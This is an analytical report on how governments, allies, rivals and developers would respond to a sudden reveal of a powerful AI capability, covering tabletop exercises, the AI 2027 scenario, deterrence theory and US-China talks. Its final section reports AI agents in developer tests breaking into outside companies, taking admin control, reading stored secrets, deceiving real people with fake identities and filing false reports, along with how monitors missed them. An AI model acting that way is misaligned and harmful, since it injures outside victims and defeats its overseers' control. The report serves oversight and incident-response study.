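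The RAND exercise is poor evidence of what a real President would do. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and RAND chose many of the officials for their interest in AI. A player who recommends mobilising against China does not have to send anyone to fight. Four runs are also too few to establish how often officials would make a particular choice, and RAND does not report how many players preferred each option.

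Some results also follow from the exercise's design. RAND hid the culprit's identity in the first turn, so players were bound to discuss attribution. Its notetakers were looking for missing capabilities and plans, and they found many. The agents spread in the second turn regardless of what the players had recommended in the first, so the exercise could not test whether any of the no-regret steps would have worked.

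Even an accurate exercise does little good if nobody acts on its findings. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Officials found confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies, and both problems remained when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

### Do other exercises agree?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the RAND exercise closest to a planned announcement of a new AI system. In six runs, players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

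Again, the response depended on whether the technical claims were true, which the players could not check. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted fast, aggressive action that bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating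 what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost what leverage it had.

Most of these exercises used RAND's format, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intelligence Rising* is a more independent check. In this longer game, players run governments and AI companies that are racing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. In these games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, and governments knew less than the companies did. Companies emphasised safety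 when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Players repeatedly stole model weights or technical secrets, and the losing side in the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

These results come from the recollections of three facilitators of a game intended partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Still, they match RAND's findings that officials tend to learn of a capability late and that cooperation is very hard to arrange once a crisis has begun.

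*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes another RAND series, of seven games, in which attribution was also slow. In these games, China exploited American anger about AI through an influence campaign and later through physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and players struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign interference in time to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants considered early warning the most urgent need.

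American officials have mostly rehearsed for a human enemy. In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss an adversary that used AI to attack Army networks, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that members of two House committees took part in a simulated Taiwan crisis with suspected Chinese attacks on ports, railways and airports. Both scenarios are plausible, but officials who have practised only for a Chinese attack may be quicker to suspect one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a more ambiguous exercise, in which players received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and then signs of foreign interference.

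AI companies hold their own rehearsals. According to an article reprinted by Ya Libnan, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI said that it does not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

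### The leak in *AI 2027*

A written scenario can follow a crisis for much longer than a two-hour game can. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is the best-known example. It follows the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In August 2027 the White House makes plans in case the United States starts to lose its lead. One option is to seize other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Few people expect this, and nobody is sure what a plan would look like, but officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

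By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make a year's progress in AI methods every week. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and want to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Allies are furious to learn that the United States has been showing them obsolete models, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but employees protest, so it creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders instead.

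The committee now has a decision much like the one in RAND's exercises. It may hand the lead to China if it stops Agent-4 and the researchers are wrong, or lose control of the AI if it continues and they are right. The chief executive suggests more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. AI 2027 then splits into two endings. It presents the one in which the race continues as more plausible, and includes the other to show how humans might stay in control.

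The authors chose how everyone in the story reacts, so the public anger is only their guess. They have since said that their biggest error was their prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although they suspect they picked a poor survey to measure it. They also expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but have seen no sign of that.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates in both directions. They noted in the original story that it showed roughly the most likely course of events, and that the authors' median forecasts for AGI were somewhat later. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027. Kokotajlo later gave late 2029 as his median for a similar milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. He then moved it to mid-2028,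 according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026 the project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, and shortened its forecasts slightly again. At 75% of the story's pace, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that neither government intervention nor anything else slows development.

### What happened in 2026

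Governments did depend on developers for information, as the European players had found. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). By then it was public that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), government testers could not verify whether OpenAI's model was safe to release, and the company had no obligation to listen to them anyway.

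The lack of agreed thresholds also caused trouble in June, when Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was an emergency. Anthropic proposed a scale for judging such flaws only after the government had forced the model offline. The open-weight rival in the European exercise also had a real counterpart, Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 was weaker than the restricted American models.

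The prediction that governments would be slow was partly right. CISA waited about nine weeks for full access to Mythos Preview, but the Commerce Department got Fable 5 switched off within hours of sending its letter. Switching off Fable 5 was easier than anything RAND's players attempted, because the agents in their scenario had spread around the world. European players had also expected a government to hesitate before acting against a national AI company, but the US administration, which was already fighting Anthropic in court, showed little hesitation.

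The year's alarms did not set off mass panic or the angry backlash described in *AI 2027*. Congress did not issue a wave of subpoenas after the Mythos leak in March. But the damage was far smaller than in the exercises, so the public's calm is weak evidence of how people would react to 26 deaths.

Officials have not yet faced the attribution problem in its dangerous form. OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody had to choose between blaming China and asking for its help. The more common problem in 2026 was that developers took weeks or months to notice or disclose what their agents had done. Even in those cases, a company had logs to search and a reputation to protect. If someone downloaded an open-weight model and its agents escaped onto stolen computers, there might be no such company, and officials would be much closer to the situation in the first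 turn of Robot Insurgency.

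## How would other countries react?

Judging by how countries reacted in 2026, allies of the country with the new system would ask for access and complain about depending on it, while its main rival would keep competing but agree to talk. Some strategists expect rival states to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. That threat would be hard to use in this case because the system would already exist when other countries learned of it.

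### Allies who relied on American models

All 12 launch partners Anthropic named for Claude Mythos Preview in April were American. Britain was probably the best-informed ally, because its AI Security Institute had tested the model itself. Governments without such an institute had to rely mostly on Anthropic's description and the British results. The organisations Anthropic planned to add in June were in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

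The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Anthropic announced that expansion. Americans lost access to both models too, but the order had singled out foreigners. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the US government had in effect used the "kill switch" that some Europeans had long feared.

In the backlash, politicians who agree on little else called for AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to run important AI services without another country's permission. They included Jordan Bardella of the French far right, Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right and Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable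 5 AI models* reports that public figures in Britain and Canada also expressed alarm, and that some now described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, warned that cutting off foreign customers was becoming normal practice. The European AI Forum (2026), an industry association, demanded an immediate summit on sovereignty. Its members would gain from European government spending on domestic AI, though the warning could still be right.

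Governments were more divided, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the US government to lift it. Commerce later lifted the order, but Axios reported in early July that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

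An ally that wants to avoid losing access to an American model again has no very good option. Few countries have the money, researchers and data centres to train their own frontier model. An open-weight model is much cheaper and nobody can switch it off, but the best ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. It is probably sensible for most hospitals and banks to keep using the American model and have a tested open-weight one ready in case they lose access.

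### Central banks and the G20

Central bankers worried more about attacks than about access. On 28 August Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. He warned that frontier AI may be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* adds that many countries still had no rules for deploying advanced models.

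Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of models. According to the FSB's press release, he also asked financial firms to make sure that they, and the outside companies they depend on, could recover from an attack. Recovery plans suit a sudden reveal because a bank can prepare them without knowing which model will cause the trouble. Bailey also feared that borrowing and optimism about AI could deepen a fall in share prices. A large attack could therefore hurt banks through the markets as well as through their computers.

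Days later, on 2 September, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States had proposed. Under the principles, governments should promote innovation and regulate AI sector by sector, without creating new AI regulators. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member agreed to the principles, but that they are not binding. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) notes that, under the principles, rules should preferably address demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones.

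That preference fits badly with a sudden reveal, because Mythos Preview had not demonstrably harmed anybody when American officials warned the banks about it in April. The principles still allow most of what Bailey wanted, because bank supervisors are existing regulators and already set rules on cyber defence.

Some American allies are also talking to China. In November Australia, a close ally, agreed to set up its own dialogue with China on AI safety, governance and uses, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. The agreement was not necessarily a reaction to the June order, since the two prime ministers also discussed trade and climate change at the meeting.

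### The theory that rivals would threaten sabotage

The best-known theory of how a rival would behave is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They named it after mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, when neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

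Suppose one country is close to building AI far more capable than any human. It might use the system to dominate every other country, or it might lose control of the system, and then every country could suffer. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. They could start by spying on it, then quietly corrupt its training runs, then hack its power supply or cooling, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. If each country expects this response, none should make an all-out bid for dominance.

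Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already roughly in this position and should try to make it stable. They suggest that states agree on which actions count as escalation, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify what happens inside them.

The theory requires a rival to see the project in time, recognise when it has become intolerable, be able to disable it, and make a threat that the other side believes. All four conditions are harder to meet when a capability is revealed only after it exists.

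Intelligence agencies may well see more than the public does, so a capability that shocks the public might not surprise Chinese intelligence. But they would have to find out what the chips in a data centre are being used for and how well that work is going. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and staff, needed weeks to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign agency might have to make the same judgement with far less evidence, such as a few stolen emails.

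It is also unclear what a rival should look for. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve very quickly. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic was serious, but it did not cross any obvious threshold. Because Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general training, a rival had no hacking project to object to.

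Disabling the system gets much harder once training is over. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary hacking model, first works in January and China learns of it in June. Sabotage the previous autumn might have delayed the developer by months. By June the developer can keep copies of the weights in several places, so destroying a data centre would not eliminate the model. Losing the computers would still slow a company that wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies of Heron as researchers. It would also delay Heron's successor, which is the best argument that MAIM could matter even after a reveal.

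Some of the targets may be in other countries. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. To attack one of those data centres, the United States would have to attack a third country. It can cut off China's access much more safely by tightening the rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, as it did in November.

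The remaining problem is making the threat credible, since an attack on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power that, after a reveal, may also have the best hacking model in the world. Secret sabotage is less dangerous, but it doesn't deter anyone who mistakes it for an engineering fault. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months and carried on enriching.

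### Resilience as an alternative

RAND researchers have been among MAIM's main critics. In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM threatens an attack before the other side has used its AI against anyone, which gives a frightened government a reason to strike early and a developer a reason to hide its work and spread it over many sites. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

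In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States rely mainly on resilience. They see danger in the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will win a decisive and lasting prize, because that belief drives an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that an enemy would gain less from attacking. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down.

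The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers put nuclear missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a surprise attack. A government that knew it could survive a first strike had less need to act on every alarming report. The same would be true after a sudden reveal. If an American official heard in June that China had its own Heron, working backups and defended networks would give the President time to check whether the report was true.

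A Rideout strategy would weaken MAIM, because threatening data centres that can survive an attack is a poor deterrent. Rideout is the better guide to how countries would react to a sudden reveal, since a country can start on it without knowing when its rival will succeed. But defences take a long time to build, as the thousands of flaws still unpatched after Project Glasswing show. And if superintelligence would let one country defeat every defence, surviving the first few weeks would not help much.

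### How China reacted

China responded publicly to Mythos Preview by calling for cooperation. In May, after Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Each government still obstructed the other's companies. The White House had accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and China had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent company with Chinese founders.

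Chinese developers kept releasing strong open-weight models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the June order, too soon for the order to have prompted the release. Kimi K3 followed in July. The order may have helped these companies by giving foreign customers a reason to want a model the US government could not switch off.

Beijing was also cautious about retaliating. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the restriction broke understandings between the two presidents. But eight days later it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and two other minerals used in electronics and weapons. A researcher at the ministry told The Straits Times that China was showing patience but had "many options".

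No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project in response to the capabilities revealed in 2026. This is only slight evidence against MAIM, because MAIM concerns how states respond to a rival's bid for dominance, and Mythos Preview was much less than that.

### Did the November talks take place?

China and the United States had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is not clear that the dialogue took place.

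| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI |
| September | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the first session, during trade talks in the United States |
| 26 September | Both governments announce a channel for AI incidents and another session in November |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI at a summit in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Date set for the second session |

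A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time was very short at the September session and that the two sides would discuss specific problems in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report.

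Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

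The incident channel could still be the most useful result of the talks. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, the United States would need to persuade China quickly that nobody had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would do that now. An investor in the same article asks who will staff each end of the channel, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

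A channel also helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. A government that suspects an attack may be even less willing to answer.

### Would a shared danger bring cooperation?

Rival countries could cooperate, but only under fairly demanding conditions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race with game theory and finds that shared risks, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, could make it worthwhile for rivals to cooperate to limit the spread of the technology. A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

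Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 5. A country that races alone gains 8 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gains 3. These payoffs leave out the risk of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 40. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when one country races and 15% when both do, each country's expected loss is 4 in the first case and 6 in the second.

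| What the other country does | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, ignoring the catastrophe | 5 | 8 |
| Races, ignoring the catastrophe | 0 | 3 |
| Holds back, counting the catastrophe | 5 | 4 |
| Races, counting the catastrophe | −4 | −3 |

Without the danger of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The danger makes holding back the better choice as long as the other country also holds back, but if the other races, racing is still less bad. Cooperation is therefore possible but risky, and each government needs some way to check what the other is doing.

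A sudden reveal could change these values in either direction. If it convinces a government that racing alone is worth 12, or 8 after the expected loss, that government will race even against a rival that holds back. If one government thinks the catastrophe is only half as likely, racing alone is worth 6 to it after the expected loss, which is also enough to make it race. Both governments will therefore hold back only if they are frightened to a similar degree, and of something that racing makes worse.

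Trump sounded less frightened of AI than Xi did in 2026. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good" and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it. In September he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, because China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more, although tests of public models in 2026 suggest it was closer to four to eight months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, thinks that Trump's confidence in the lead made him more willing to talk. If Chan is right, a sudden reveal from a Chinese developer could end the talks when they were most needed.

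Cooperation looks more likely on dangers that neither government wants to use against the other. Both would lose if criminals got a model that could design a virus, and both would want to know if an attack by stray AI agents was an accident. An agreement to slow AI development is much harder to reach, because each government would give up something it hopes to use.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 badly frightened the United States and the Soviet Union, and they then managed the easier kind of cooperation. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. But both kept building weapons, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet stockpile was roughly ten times as large as it had been during the crisis.

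## How quickly can a developer stop its own AI agents?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that a developer can begin stopping its own agents within hours of discovering a problem, but discovering it often takes weeks or months. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet, but the earliest break-in it uncovered that week had happened about three months before.

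An emergency stop takes five steps. Staff have to notice that an agent is misbehaving, judge that the alarm is real, decide to act, cut off the agent's computing power and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems), and warn anyone it may have harmed. The table shows what is known about how long this took in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the activity stopped | When outsiders were told |
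|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July and shut down the last known version on 29 July | Hugging Face 20 July, public 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins | From April, exact dates unknown | 23 and 24 July | End of each run unknown, all hacking tests halted 23 July | Victims from 27 July, public 30 July |
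| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Unknown | Victims unknown, public in September |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | July | Unknown | Unknown | Public 4 August |
| Meta's model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public by August |
| Google's model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public by September |
| Anthropic's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | Unknown, but before 9 October | Officials 8 October, public 9 October |
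| Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | After discovery, exact date unknown | Police 7 October, public 9 October |

The Meta case comes from CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and the Google case from The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Reports differ on when the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) and other reports give August 2026.

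### Noticing takes longest

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came six days later, and it concerned odd activity on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and, as OpenAI acknowledged, had stopped it on its own computers. The victim therefore noticed the break-in before the company whose models had carried it out. (In an unrelated OpenAI run on 26 May, agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts, which may be why one list of incidents dates the break-in to May.)

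Anthropic found the break-ins by its AI agents by searching old records, a search it began on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within a day. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

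That seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time. It had told its models that they had no internet access and believed this was true, so nobody was watching for an attack on a real company. Both developers had also switched off the safeguards they apply to customers, because a hacking test is meant to measure everything a model can do. But Anthropic later reported that the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even checking every few hours would have given it several chances to catch one before it finished.

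Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records. It found the fourth break-in, which happened in January, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It has since added live monitors that reliably block such behaviour in its own tests. Automated monitoring still misses some misconduct, so an absence of alerts does not prove that there was none.

Someone other than the developer may be running the agent. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 when the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model's internet access in that test was intentional. An outside tester can stop its own run, but the developer may not know there is anything to stop until the tester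 reports it.

### Is the alarm real, and who decides?

An alarm system that checks everything will mostly flag things that don't matter. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Human reviewers would have had to read more than a million transcripts for each bad run. But the first pass looked only for signs of internet access, and a live alarm can be much more selective.

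Hacking tests make a serious incident harder to recognise, because staff expect to see hacking. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking test but did not recognise how serious it was, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

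A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's report as an admission that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

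Someone on call will find it hard to stop an expensive experiment that belongs to another team. If the danger isn't real, stopping the experiment wastes that team's work, while the harm from letting it run is uncertain and may fall on a company the person on call has never dealt with. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incidents had also failed to grasp the significance of what the agents were doing. The company now plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

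OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure. Under the procedure it described in August, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff would have let the test continue unless they had a reason to stop it.

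On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 of the company's stored passwords, keys and other secrets. If the new rule had applied, the pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours earlier.

OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. An alert would not have been enough by itself, since OpenAI had one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change. It could still fail if staff dismiss an alert as a false alarm because it came from the hacking test, so much depends on the severity levels that OpenAI is still writing. People also still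 have to respond, though the company is working on a system that would end a test if nobody does.

### Cutting off the agents

Stopping one program takes seconds, but finding everything that needs stopping takes longer, because an agent may have started other programs, created accounts or left keys that a later agent can use. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six software environments, all of which the company's models had set up.

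By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work using that family of research models was shut down, and they had locked away the weights. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It then found another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI took ten days from the first stop to shut down the last known version, even though all these models ran on computers it controlled.

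A company could stop its agents much faster if it kept a current list of every running copy and gave each agent its own credentials, which staff could cancel without breaking anything else. OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests or all agents of a particular type at once. Responders also need to save a machine's records before wiping it, or they may never find out whom the agents harmed.

Developers can't rely on agents to stop themselves. One of Anthropic's agents stopped when it worked out that its target was a real company, but that may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The model behind the January break-in apparently couldn't abort its task before it attacked outsiders. Giving every agent a simple way to quit would take little effort, even if agents don't always use it.

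### Warning the people affected

A developer can't fully stop its agents alone if they have taken somebody else's credentials. Only Hugging Face could cancel its own credentials, and it had already replaced two of them when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it identified the company as a victim, and Anthropic began notifying victims a weekend after identifying them. Anthropic took nine days after discovering the false murder tip to tell the Philadelphia police, even though the website's name made it obvious whom to contact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A police spam filter had caught the tip before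 any investigator saw it.

A developer may have some good reasons to wait before disclosing an incident. It may not know who the victim is, it may need to fix a vulnerability before describing it, or its early account may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because its models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

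The sensible response is to announce what the agents did first and explain it later. Early disclosure also helps people beyond the immediate victims. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had gone public, and CPO Magazine describes a "small storm" of similar disclosures from other developers. If OpenAI had waited three months to tell anyone, Anthropic's victims might have remained unaware for three months longer.

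### When does switching off work?

A developer's off switch works only if the model is hosted, nobody outside has a copy of the weights, the developer is willing to use the switch, and somebody knows what the fault is, or at least which model or activity to stop. Of these conditions, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act addresses the developer's willingness.

| Situation | Hosted model | No outside copies | Willing developer | Known fault |
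|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fault confirmed | Yes | Yes | Needed | Yes |
| Hosted model, nobody has noticed | Yes | Yes | Has no reason to act yet | No |
| Somebody has stolen the weights | Only the developer's own copies | No | Cannot stop the thief's copy | Only if somebody detects the theft or misuse |
| Open-weight release | No, for downloaded copies | No | Cannot stop downloaded copies | Perhaps, but each user decides what to do |

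Even a developer willing to stop its AI agents may have to do so again within weeks if it stops only the activity it has already caught. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July and had cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests, but in August a model in a different kind of test filed 19 visa applications on the US State Department's website. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that in October the company extended the ban on live internet access to all its internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably detected such behaviour. The harm was small because nobody had processed the applications.

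After a theft, a shutdown would leave the thief's copy running and could make matters worse. Suppose that criminals steal Heron, the imaginary hacking model, while hundreds of companies are using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. If the developer withdraws it, those companies lose a tool that the criminals still have. It would usually make more sense to keep the service running for defenders and cancel any credentials the thief may have taken with the weights.

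With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, and hosting sites can remove the original. Responsible users might switch within days. But anyone who wants the faulty version can keep it, and the developer cannot shut down agents that have spread onto computers around the world.

### The cost of stopping by mistake

Staff should need better evidence to pause a public model than to pause an internal test. Pausing a test delays some research and wastes some computing time, but pausing a public model can stop a hospital from summarising patients' records or a bank from checking suspicious payments.

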